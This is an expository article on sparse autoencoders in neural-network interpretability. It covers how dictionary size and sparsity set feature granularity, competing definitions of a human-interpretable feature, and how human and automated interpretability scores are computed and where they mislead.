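# Human interpretability as a criterion for choosing the scale of learned features in neural networks

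## Learned features and the settings that fix their scale

Interpretability research tries to explain, in terms a person can follow, what a trained neural network computes. One of its most used tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites the internal numbers of the first as a sum of a few items from a long learned list. Each item is a learned feature, and many have a plain meaning, such as a feature that responds to Arabic script or one that responds to strings of DNA letters. Whoever trains the SAE must choose the length of the list, which largely determines how broad or narrow the features are. An SAE with a short list may have one feature for the word "the" in mathematical prose, while one with a longer list may have a separate feature for "the" in writing about machine learning. A common criterion for choosing the length is human interpretability, meaning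 whether people, or language models standing in for them, can say what each feature means.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation, which later layers use in their computations. In some layers, each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to interpret an activation is to look at each neuron separately.

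Individual neurons can sometimes be interpreted on their own, but often they can't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and they call a neuron or learned feature monosemantic if it responds to one coherent thing.

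The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A space of d dimensions can contain at most d directions at right angles to one another, but if small overlaps are tolerable, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d. A network could therefore give each of a very large number of features its own direction, as long as only a few are present on any one input. The overlaps cause interference, so when one feature is active, every feature with an overlapping direction looks slightly active too.

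To see when it helps a network to store more features than it has dimensions, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present on most inputs, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

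That experiment demonstrates superposition in a toy model. For large networks, superposition remains an inference, and polysemantic neurons alone don't prove it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two features at right angles, which don't overlap, also produce polysemantic neurons if their directions sit at 45 degrees to the neurons' axes.

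### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

If the hypothesis holds, an activation is a sum of a few directions from a long, unknown list. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". An SAE is meant to recover the list from the activations.

It does so in three steps. The encoder holds a vector of weights eᵢ for each learned feature i. It takes the dot product of these weights with the activation x (multiply number by number, then add up) and adds a constant bᵢ. A threshold then turns the result into the feature's strength zᵢ. In the simplest version, ReLU, any negative result becomes zero and the feature stays silent. Last comes the decoder, which holds a direction dᵢ of length one for each feature. It adds these directions up in proportion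 to their strengths, together with a constant vector c, to give the rebuilt activation x̂:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Training adjusts all the weights, constants and directions over a great many activations (8 billion in the Bricken study) so as to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and so pushes the SAE to use few of them. The trainer sets λ, and a higher λ increases sparsity but worsens the reconstruction. Some versions change the threshold instead. JumpReLU learns a separate cut-off for each feature. TopK keeps the k largest readings, sets the rest to zero, and needs no penalty. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI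 used TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* to train an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

The loss contains no labels and no term for what later layers do with the activation. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that features learned this way could in theory reflect structure in the training text that has no bearing on how the network works, so they had to test separately whether the features affect the output.

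A small case shows the arithmetic. Take activations of just two numbers and three directions 120 degrees apart, an arrangement that Shi and colleagues also use:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions, the constants are zero, and the network has stored only feature 1, at strength 2. The activation is (2, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the SAE rebuilds 2 × d₁ = (2, 0) exactly. Three features can therefore fit into two dimensions without loss when only one is active.

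Suppose feature 1 is present at strength 2 and feature 2 at strength 1. The activation is (1.5, 0.87) and the dot products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5. Only feature 1 fires, even though feature 2 is also present. The SAE reconstructs the activation as (1.5, 0), with a squared error of 0.75.

This is easy to fix by adding a fourth direction, d₄ = (0.87, 0.5), which points along the poorly reconstructed activation, and switching to TopK with k = 1. The fourth reading is 1.73, the largest of the four, and 1.73 × d₄ gives (1.5, 0.87). The error drops from 0.75 to zero with a single feature active, and d₁ still reconstructs the first activation correctly. But d₄ represents only a combination of features 1 and 2, and giving that combination its own entry lowers the loss.

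### Dictionary size and L0

Two settings control how broad or narrow learned features are (their granularity). Dictionary size, or width, is the number n of directions the SAE may learn. L0 is the average number of learned features active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The trainer sets L0 directly with TopK and otherwise tunes it through λ.

Together, the two settings determine how often a typical feature fires. If L0 out of n features are active on an average token, the average feature is active on a fraction L0/n of all tokens. For *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each had fewer than 300 features active per token. About 2% of the features in the smallest dictionary and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that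 they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Excluding dead features, the average feature fires on at most one token in about 3,400 in the smallest dictionary and one in about 39,000 in the largest. A feature that fires so rarely will usually be about something more specific, although rarity and specificity aren't quite the same.

Increasing the dictionary size lowers the reconstruction error. It adds features for things the smaller dictionary missed and replaces some broad features with several narrower ones (feature splitting). Past a certain size, many of the extra features may be dead.

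Raising L0 lowers the error differently, by letting more directions be active on each input, which makes a separate entry for each combination less necessary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. An SAE with six features can represent every colored shape by activating two at a time, such as "blue" and "square". An SAE with nine features can have one for each combination and activate only "blue square". The sparsity penalty favors the second SAE, which is larger but sparser, even though the network itself has only the six features.

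Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, raising L0 made features harder to explain by simple token patterns but made it easier to find single features that match known categories such as sentiment. Both trends no longer held once L0 came close to the number of dimensions in the activation, where rebuilding the activation becomes trivial.

A choice of L0 can also be clearly wrong, at least when the true features are known. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, the SAE's learned features mixed in parts of features that tend to occur together and subtracted parts of those that tend not to. They suggest that the equivalent in a language model would be a feature for French poetry that includes a nonsensical negative component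 of Harry Potter. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but it learned many correctly. They believe that most SAEs in use have too low an L0.

In practice, people often choose these settings by rules of thumb. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes a typical approach, in which the dictionary has four times as many features as the activation has dimensions and the penalty is tuned until about 50 features are active. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, found that the best L0 varies with the task and recommends 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise.

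### An error that keeps falling

Training minimizes the reconstruction error, but this error doesn't identify the right dictionary size because it keeps falling as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results in which the error has two parts: one that shrinks as a power of the dictionary size n, and a floor that depends only on the number of active features k. They measure error relative to the error from always guessing the average activation. For k = 32, the formula gives a floor of about 0.20, and each doubling of the dictionary cuts the error above that floor by about 11%. Going from 131,000 features to 16.8 million lowers the total error from roughly 0.42 to 0.30. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports a similar rate for SAEs trained on numerical summaries of scientific abstracts, with each doubling cutting the error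 by 8% to 12%.

As the dictionary grows, error keeps falling toward a floor, so the curve has no bend that would mark where to stop. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted such curves to 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. They found that the benefit of a larger dictionary varied between layers in line with the geometry of the activations. A rule such as "stop when doubling the dictionary gains less than 5%" would therefore give different sizes at different layers, and those differences might reflect the geometry of the activations more than the number of features in the network.

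An SAE with infinitely many features, only one of them active at a time, could assign a direction to every possible activation and reconstruct them all perfectly. Gao and colleagues call this solution "completely structure-less and uninteresting". They also consider it unfair to compare reconstruction errors across dictionary sizes, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach.

Reconstruction error can even be lower for a wrong dictionary than for a correct one. In the artificial case with 50 known features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAE trained at an L0 of 5 with one they built by hand from the 50 correct directions and held to the same limit. The trained SAE, which blended features, had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct one.

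### No list to check against

The natural remedy would be to compare the learned features with the network's own units, meaning the variables that the network computes and that its later layers use, whether or not people can name them. Nobody has a list of these units for a real language model. Researchers have one only for artificial data that they generated themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tests four types of SAE on artificial activations of 100 numbers, generated from 3,200 known directions, with the correct dictionary size and the correct L0. In the more realistic version, where some features are far more common than others, the SAEs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent, while TopK recovered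 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered almost all of the directions and another type found 3 of the 3,200. The results depend heavily on the data and the method, but they show that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, even when both settings are correct.

No one knows the right settings for a real network. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data, assumes that SAEs for language models always have fewer features than the model does. That may well be true, but no one knows how many features the model has, and the number of features in an SAE isn't a count of anything in the network either. Shi and colleagues repeat a warning from the release of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, that a dictionary with 30 million entries would not establish that the model has 30 million features, since many entries probably overlap.

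Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would tell them whether an SAE was working, but found none that satisfied them. They relied instead on a mix of signs, the first of which was whether the features seemed interpretable on manual inspection. Interpretability now also helps researchers choose dictionary sizes. *Med-SegLens* (2026), a study of networks that outline structures in medical images, compares dictionaries 8, 16 and 32 times as long as the activation. The smallest gave broad features that were harder to interpret, and the largest gave fragments and many dead features. The study uses 16, partly because the features at that size made the most sense.

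Researchers can use human understanding as a reference for choosing the scale of features, whereas they have no list of the network's own units. But human understanding may be the wrong reference. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as a concept that humans understand but held back, because a network might rely on something that nobody understands yet. They give the example of AlphaFold, a protein-folding system that could have discovered a chemical structure chemists have no name for. Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. It therefore remains a question whether researchers may choose the scale at which people understand the features, and what that choice would show about the network.

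## What makes a feature interpretable to a human

Using human interpretability to choose the scale of features requires deciding what counts as understanding a feature. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) noted in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that the field had no consensus on how to gauge the interpretability of a learned feature. They used "feature" for any entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary, whether or not anyone could interpret it. At least four definitions of "interpretable" are in use, and a feature can meet one without meeting the others.

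### Four definitions

- Concept match: the feature fires on instances of a concept that people already have, such as Arabic script.
- Prediction: someone can write a label for the feature that lets another person predict which new texts it will fire on.
- Input–output fit: the label predicts when the feature fires and also fits what the feature does to the network's output.
- Agreement: people who study the feature independently arrive at the same label.

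Concept match requires a list of concepts made in advance. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched the features of SAEs for image networks to concepts that human annotators had marked, then tested the matches on pairs of synthetic images that differ in exactly one attribute. The method takes little effort once the annotations exist, but a feature can score well only if its concept is on the list.

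A feature can count as interpretable if a person can use its label to predict when it activates. This definition doesn't require a fixed list of concepts, so a label can be a whole sentence about something that has no name. Bricken and colleagues ask for a description that makes sense on a diverse set of texts, including artificial ones written to test it. Most automated interpretability scores use the prediction definition, with language models in place of people.

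Bricken and colleagues also ask that a feature's effect on the network's output fit the inputs that activate it. One of their examples is a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer network. When they set the feature to zero, the network became worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held it at its maximum while the network continued a list of numbers, the network produced Arabic script.

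In other cases, a feature's input and output ends have different meanings. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, give the example of a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and, when strengthened, makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely. The label "cats" matches a familiar concept and predicts when the feature fires, but it doesn't describe the effect on the output. They had an AI agent write separate labels for the two ends of features from a Gemma 2 model. Among features with reliable labels at both ends, the two meanings differed for 70.7%. Most of these features would therefore fail a strict version of input–output fit, which requires one label for both ends, even though people could predict when they fire.

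Under a looser version, the input and output labels need only be related in a way that makes sense. Bricken and colleagues found a feature that fires on single digits in base64, a format that writes arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The feature makes other base64 characters more likely to come next, but not digits. Two digits in a row would form one token, so a digit that stands alone can't have another digit after it. The input and output labels differ, but their relation is clear to anyone who knows how the text is split into tokens.

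### Precision and coverage

A label can go wrong by including things on which the feature stays silent, or by leaving out things on which it fires. Two measures separate these errors:

precision = the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature fires

coverage = the share of texts on which the feature fires that fit the label

Suppose a feature fires on every mention of a cat and on nothing else. The label "mammals" has full coverage but low precision, while "Siamese cats" has full precision but low coverage. Terminology varies between papers. Bricken and colleagues treat the feature as a detector, so they call the label's coverage "specificity" and its precision "sensitivity".

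Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which one learned feature fires, about 620 times its share of the training text. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. But the feature often fails to fire on Arabic text. In a random sample, it missed five instances of the prefix "al-" (the Arabic "the"), and a different Arabic-script feature fired there instead. The label "Arabic script" therefore describes the feature well but isn't enough to predict when it fires.

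The texts on which a feature fires can show whether it fires on texts that don't match its description, but not whether it misses texts that do. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for such misses without using labels. They gave a language model 15 texts on which a feature fired, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many made the feature fire. In an SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the similar texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

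The generated texts might have been the problem, so Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 texts that failed to trigger a feature with examples that did. The raters, who didn't know which texts were which, called 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of texts that had triggered the feature. The failures were therefore mostly due to the features. Only about 6% of the high-scoring features were affected, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded about four-fifths of their original sample because those features were too rare or stopped firing when the text was shortened.

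Liu and colleagues test a feature's label on texts written by a language model. Some of the texts fit the label, and others are near misses that fall just outside it. The feature passes if it fires on at least 80% of the texts that fit and stays inactive on at least 80% of the near misses. If it fires on too many near misses, the label is too narrow.

Precision matters when choosing a scale because a broad label can still have high coverage as features get narrower. One of the dictionaries in the Bricken study has three features that each fire on a different part of base64 text. The label "base64" has high coverage but low precision for each of them. Someone who looked only at firing examples could give all three the same label and consider them explained.

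### What an interpretable feature may still lack

Papers often use "interpretable" alongside "monosemantic", "atomic", "faithful" and "causal", but a feature can be interpretable without having the other properties. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles. The label "Socrates or Los Angeles" has perfect precision and coverage, so the feature passes the prediction test, but it is polysemantic because its two triggers are unrelated. A good label therefore shows that a feature is monosemantic only if the allowed labels are restricted in some way.

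An atomic feature is one that an explanation doesn't break down further. The "blue square" feature Leask and colleagues describe is easy to name and responds to one coherent thing, but it can be broken down into "blue" and "square". Zhang and Wang define atomicity relative to the units a researcher chooses for the explanation, so it isn't a fixed property of the network.

Zhang and Wang call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the network's internal computation, but a faithful explanation can still be hard to understand. In their example, a network reads a syllogism concluding that Socrates is mortal. An analysis might correctly identify the token "Socrates" as important to the output, but the reader wouldn't know whether the network was responding to the name, its place as the subject of a premise, or the capital letter.

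Finally, a feature can be interpretable even if the network never uses it. Zhang and Wang set out five criteria for a good dictionary and stress that meeting them isn't sufficient for causal use, which also depends on what later layers do with the features. For example, a direction could track Arabic script perfectly and be easy to label, but if no later layer used it, setting it to zero wouldn't change the network's output.

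### A pattern that needed decoding

The third base64 feature in the Bricken study is a good test of the definitions. One of the other two fires mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The first clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. This suggested that the feature might fire on base64 strings that encode ordinary text rather than images or other data.

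To check this, they decoded the strings on which each feature fired most strongly. Base64 turns every three characters of text into four, so a string gives readable text only if the decoding starts at the right place. They looked for the stretch of each string that yielded the most printable characters. The top examples for the third feature contained stretches that decoded to ASCII, the standard code for English letters and punctuation. None of the top examples for the other two did, which makes it less likely that the readable text came from luck in choosing the stretches. The evidence covers only the strongest examples, though, and the researchers didn't measure the label's precision or coverage.

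The feature was uninterpretable by the prediction test before the decoding and interpretable after it, although neither the feature nor the network had changed. Even a person who knew the label would need a decoder to apply it. Concept match depends on whether someone had put "base64 that encodes text" on the list, which seems unlikely. Agreement could have been misleading, since several raters without the clue might all have concluded that there was no pattern.

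Interpretability depends on how much effort someone puts into understanding a feature. Bricken and colleagues mention features that they understood only after a closer look. So if a rater fails to find a label, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Who is looking

Whether a feature is interpretable also depends on what the observer knows. A feature that fires on descriptions of one rare disease might look like a set of unrelated symptoms to most people, while a doctor could name it at once. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of SAEs for medical search, gave five medical experts the labels of 30 features, drawn from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, and asked whether each feature would fire on a given passage. Their averaged answers were right for 27 of the 30 passages. The result shows that experts can use such labels, but no laypeople took the test,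 so it doesn't show whether they could too.

Ordinary readers may be enough to judge whether the features of a general language model are interpretable. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators with high-school-level English took a label-and-predict test on 30 features from a Gemma 2 model. Their predictions matched those of a language model 97.3% of the time.

Interpretability also depends on the observer's vocabulary. The Arabic-script feature fires on Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, so without a name for the script, an observer might label it "Arabic or Farsi or Urdu". But the grouping has a basis beyond its short name, because the three languages share a script and the feature makes characters in that script more likely. Bricken and colleagues also describe a neuron that responds to a mixture of languages other than English. The label "non-English" is just as short, but it mainly describes the absence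 of English. They suggest that the network can store these languages in superposition because they rarely occur together. A rater could find both labels equally natural, even though "Arabic script" may describe a single thing and "non-English" a collection of separate things. Limiting the length of a label would rule out "Socrates or Los Angeles" but not "non-English".

### Which texts the observer sees

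The choice of examples can completely change what a feature appears to mean. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran a large collection of sentences through BERT, a language model from Google, and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in the last layer. With questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 seemed to be about the meaning of songs. With sentences from Wikipedia, its top examples described historical events and began with a date. With sentences from novels, they were about people taking objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or bag.

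This was common. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether these were the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or random sentences. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions, and 14% of the sets of random sentences. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections of text.

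Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ones furthest in any given direction tend to be neighbors and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own region, so different neighbors lie furthest in that direction in each collection. The annotators saw real patterns, but these described small clusters of sentences rather than the direction's general meaning. The study also found some directions with a consistent meaning, along which the frequency of certain words rose or fell steadily in all four collections.

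Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and random directions, not SAE features, and used only the top ten examples. Later studies often sample weaker activations too, but the basic problem remains because any label is based on a finite set of texts. Zhang and Wang point out that evidence for monosemanticity depends on the test data, who writes the explanation, who evaluates it, and how fine-grained the concepts are supposed to be.

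A fair comparison between dictionary sizes would therefore hold the observers, the effort and the texts constant. Even then, a fixed amount of time per feature could make a fine-grained dictionary look less interpretable than it is, because narrow features probably need more investigation, as the ASCII feature did.

### Defining features without an observer

If features were defined as things that people understand, the ASCII feature would have become a feature only when someone decoded the strings. Elhage and colleagues made a similar objection to this definition with their AlphaFold example, and considered two alternatives.

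One possible definition of a feature is any function of the input. This seems too permissive, because it would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat" or "car". The features that a definition is meant to capture seem to be basic building blocks for reasoning about the data, and the same ones form reliably in different networks.

Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron. Curve detectors qualify because they appear in many vision networks above a certain size. People don't need to be able to name the property. Elhage and colleagues concede that the definition is slightly circular. They also note that even arbitrarily large networks can keep many features in superposition, although any particular feature should eventually get its own neuron if features differ in importance. The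 definition therefore works well for properties that already have a neuron, but helps little with those that researchers have seen only in superposition, which SAEs are meant to find.

Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and found that many neurons were still polysemantic. A small calculation shows why. Suppose four features A, B, C and D are equally common, never occur together, and each determine the next token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. The network's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gives to the correct token.

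If the neuron fires only on A, the network predicts A's token with certainty and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time:

loss = ¼ × 0 + ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires on both A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens:

loss = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so removing superposition isn't enough to give each feature its own neuron. The calculation doesn't refute the definition, which is about sufficiently large networks, because the trade-off might not arise in a network with spare neurons.

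The definition also doesn't specify a scale for features. A large network might dedicate a neuron to dogs, and a larger one might dedicate neurons to individual breeds. Dogs and each of the breeds would all count as features. Elhage and colleagues weren't strongly attached to this definition and thought it important not to settle on one too early.

### What human raters found

Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no measure of interpretability more than human judgment. One of the study's authors therefore rated features and neurons without knowing which were which. Top examples can make a polysemantic neuron look monosemantic, so the researchers divided each feature's range of activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from across the range. The rater first formed an interpretation and then gave points for:

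- confidence in the interpretation (0 to 3)
- how well the tokens with high activation fit it (0 to 5)
- how well the effects on the output fit it (0 to 3)
- whether output effects that didn't fit were clearly separated in size from those that did (0 or 1)
- how specific the interpretation was (0 to 3)

The maximum score is 14, because the single point for separation isn't available when all the output effects fit. The author rated 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 for the features and 0 for the neurons. A score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form a hypothesis, and the researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

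The gap is large enough that small errors in rating wouldn't explain it. But one person, who had helped write the rubric, did all the ratings, so it's unclear whether other people would have interpreted the features the same way. The study also excluded 460 of the 4,096 features in the dictionary because they never fired or fired extremely rarely, and the researchers had the impression that almost none of the extremely rare ones were interpretable.

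The rubric may also be biased toward narrow features. It awards up to three points for a specific interpretation, which is easier to give for a narrow feature than for a broad one. A finer dictionary could therefore score higher even if its features were no easier to understand.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used more raters to test whether their new type of SAE, which determines whether a feature fires separately from how strongly it fires, had more interpretable features than the standard type. Five people rated 150 features from one language model and seven rated 192 from another, in random order and without knowing which type of SAE each feature came from. They wrote an explanation of each feature if they had one and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the feature was interpretable.

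With the answers counted as 2, 1 and 0, the new SAEs scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26 (p = 0.06). The researchers concluded that the new features were at least comparable but not definitely better. Since 342 ratings didn't clearly separate two types of SAE, separating two similar dictionary sizes would probably take many more.

Each of those features went to a single rater, so the study doesn't measure agreement either. Other studies do measure it, but often for something weaker than agreement on a label. Bolukbasi and colleagues counted how often both annotators found a pattern, even if they found different ones. Their annotators also differed widely in how many patterns they found, from 0.56 to 1.6 per direction. Liu and colleagues had two researchers separately rate 40 features on how well an explanation linked the feature's two ends.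 One researcher's pass-or-fail verdicts matched the automated ones for 95% of the features, and the other's matched for 92.5%.

Agreement was much lower in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), where nine people rated explanations of two other kinds of neural network for qualities such as comprehensibility and correctness. For one of the networks, they gave the same rating about 32% of the time, roughly what chance would produce. The study attributes this to differences in expertise and notes that 78% of the ratings were within one point of each other. But ratings on a short scale often land within a point of each other by chance, so the 78% figure is weak evidence of agreement.

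## How interpretability is scored, and how stable the scores are

People can't rate millions of features by hand, so researchers leave most of the scoring to language models.

### The automated pipeline

The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. The researcher runs the network and its SAE over a collection of text and saves passages on which each feature fires.
2. A language model, the explainer, reads some of these passages and writes a label for the feature.
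3. A second language model, the scorer, reads the label and a new set of passages and predicts which of them make the feature fire.
4. The researcher compares the predictions with what the feature actually did.

Each step involves choices. For example, in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) collected 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, showed the explainer the ten on which a feature fired most strongly, and asked for a label of one or two sentences. They then compared four ways of turning the scorer's answers into a number.

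In simulation, the scorer predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predicted strengths p and the actual strengths a, where p̄ and ā are their averages:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the feature, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Simulation is the most demanding test of interpretability as prediction, because the label has to convey how strongly the feature is active as well as whether it is active. It also takes a lot of work, since the scorer has to produce so many numbers.

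Detection asks only whether a passage makes the feature fire anywhere. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the scorer ranks a random firing passage above a random silent one, with ties counting as half. When the scorer answers only yes or no, this reduces to a simple average:

detection = ½ × (share of firing passages that get a "yes" + share of silent passages that get a "no")

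Random guessing scores 0.5. Detection also defines interpretability in terms of prediction, but a label can score well by describing the topic of a passage even if it misses the word that activates the feature.

Fuzzing applies the prediction definition to single tokens by testing whether a label fits the specific tokens where a feature fires. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. In some passages the marks are on the tokens where the feature fires, and in others they are on the wrong tokens. The formula is the same as for detection, with correctly and incorrectly marked passages in place of firing and silent ones.

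For purity, the scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the label, as 0 (not at all), 1 (partly) or 2 (clearly), instead of predicting firing. The researcher discards the passages rated 1 and ranks the rest by how strongly the feature fires on them. For each passage rated 2, the researcher calculates the share of passages rated 2 from the top of the list down to and including that one. Purity is the average of these shares. If the passages ranked first, second and fourth are rated 2 and the others are rated 0, purity is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 ≈ 0.92. Purity is close to the concept-match definition, since it treats the label as a concept and measures how well the feature picks it out, but the concept comes from the explainer instead of a list made in advance.

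### One feature, twenty passages

Suppose a feature fires on mentions of cats of any kind, including lions. The explainer happens to see mostly house cats and writes the label "pet cats". The scorer then reads ten passages on which the feature fires and ten random ones on which it doesn't:

| | Scorer answers "yes" | Scorer answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 8 | 2 |
| Feature is silent | 1 | 9 |

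The two misses are passages about lions, and the false alarm is a passage about a pet shop. The detection score is ½ × (8/10 + 9/10) = 0.85.

If the label is changed to "mammals", all ten firing passages fit it, and perhaps one of the ten random passages mentions a dog. The score rises to ½ × (10/10 + 9/10) = 0.95, even though the label is wrong about dogs, horses and whales. Random passages rarely come close to what a feature responds to, so they are a poor test of whether a label is too broad. Near misses like those Liu and colleagues used would show that it is.

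The equal split between firing and silent passages can also hide how imprecise an explanation would be on ordinary text. In the table, the feature fires on eight of the nine passages that the scorer picks for "pet cats", a precision of 89%. If the feature instead fired on one passage in 1,000 and the scorer's error rates stayed the same, then out of 10,000 passages the scorer would correctly pick 8 of the 10 firing ones and wrongly pick 999 of the 9,990 silent ones. Precision would drop below 1%, while the detection score would still be 0.85. Finer dictionaries have rarer features, so for them the gap between the score and performance on ordinary text can be especially large.

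SAEBench uses a related score. As Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, define it, the score is the share of M passages for which the scorer's answer ŷ matches the truth y:

score = (number of passages with ŷ = y) / M

This score equals the detection score when there are as many firing passages as silent ones, but the two can differ a lot otherwise. If 90 of 100 passages are silent, a scorer that always answers "no" gets 0.90 on this score and 0.50 on detection. Values of this score are therefore comparable only between tests with the same proportion of silent passages.

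### Firing without effects

None of these scores depends on whether the label fits what the feature does to the network's output, so none follows the input–output definition. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this by shuffling the decoder of an SAE for Gemma 2, so that each feature fired on the same texts as before but added some other feature's direction to the rebuilt activation. The SAEBench interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while the score on a test of whether features can change one fact about an entity without changing others fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

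Wang and colleagues compared the same interpretability score with steering performance. In steering, a researcher adds a feature's direction to the activations while the network generates text, and a language model then judges whether the text expresses the feature's concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently. Across 90 SAEs for three language models, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between interpretability and steering was about 0.30, meaning that the two measures put about 65% of pairs of SAEs in the same order, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. The correlation was clearest for the sparsest SAEs, with an L0 of about 50, and was absent or slightly negative above an L0 of 500, though each of these groups had only 15 SAEs. All 90 had about 16,000 features, so the study doesn't show whether dictionary size changes the relationship.

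### Scoring without a label

A low score can mean that the feature is hard to understand, that the explainer wrote a bad label, or that the scorer misapplied a good one. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) remove the label by adapting a test for topic models in which people look for the word that doesn't belong.

In their version, called intruder detection, the judge sees five passages. Four make the feature fire at roughly the same strength, and the other, the intruder, doesn't. The tokens on which the feature fires are highlighted, and a similar number of random tokens are highlighted in the intruder. The judge tries to pick out the intruder, and the feature's score is the share of correct answers over many such sets, where guessing would give 20%.

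A score obtained this way doesn't depend on the explainer's prompt, the wording of the label or any limit on its length. The method also doesn't assume that people can put what they understand into a short phrase. Paulo and Belrose call a feature interpretable if a person can intuitively tell passages where it fires from passages where it doesn't. This is still a form of the prediction definition, but the judge works from examples and doesn't have to state a rule.

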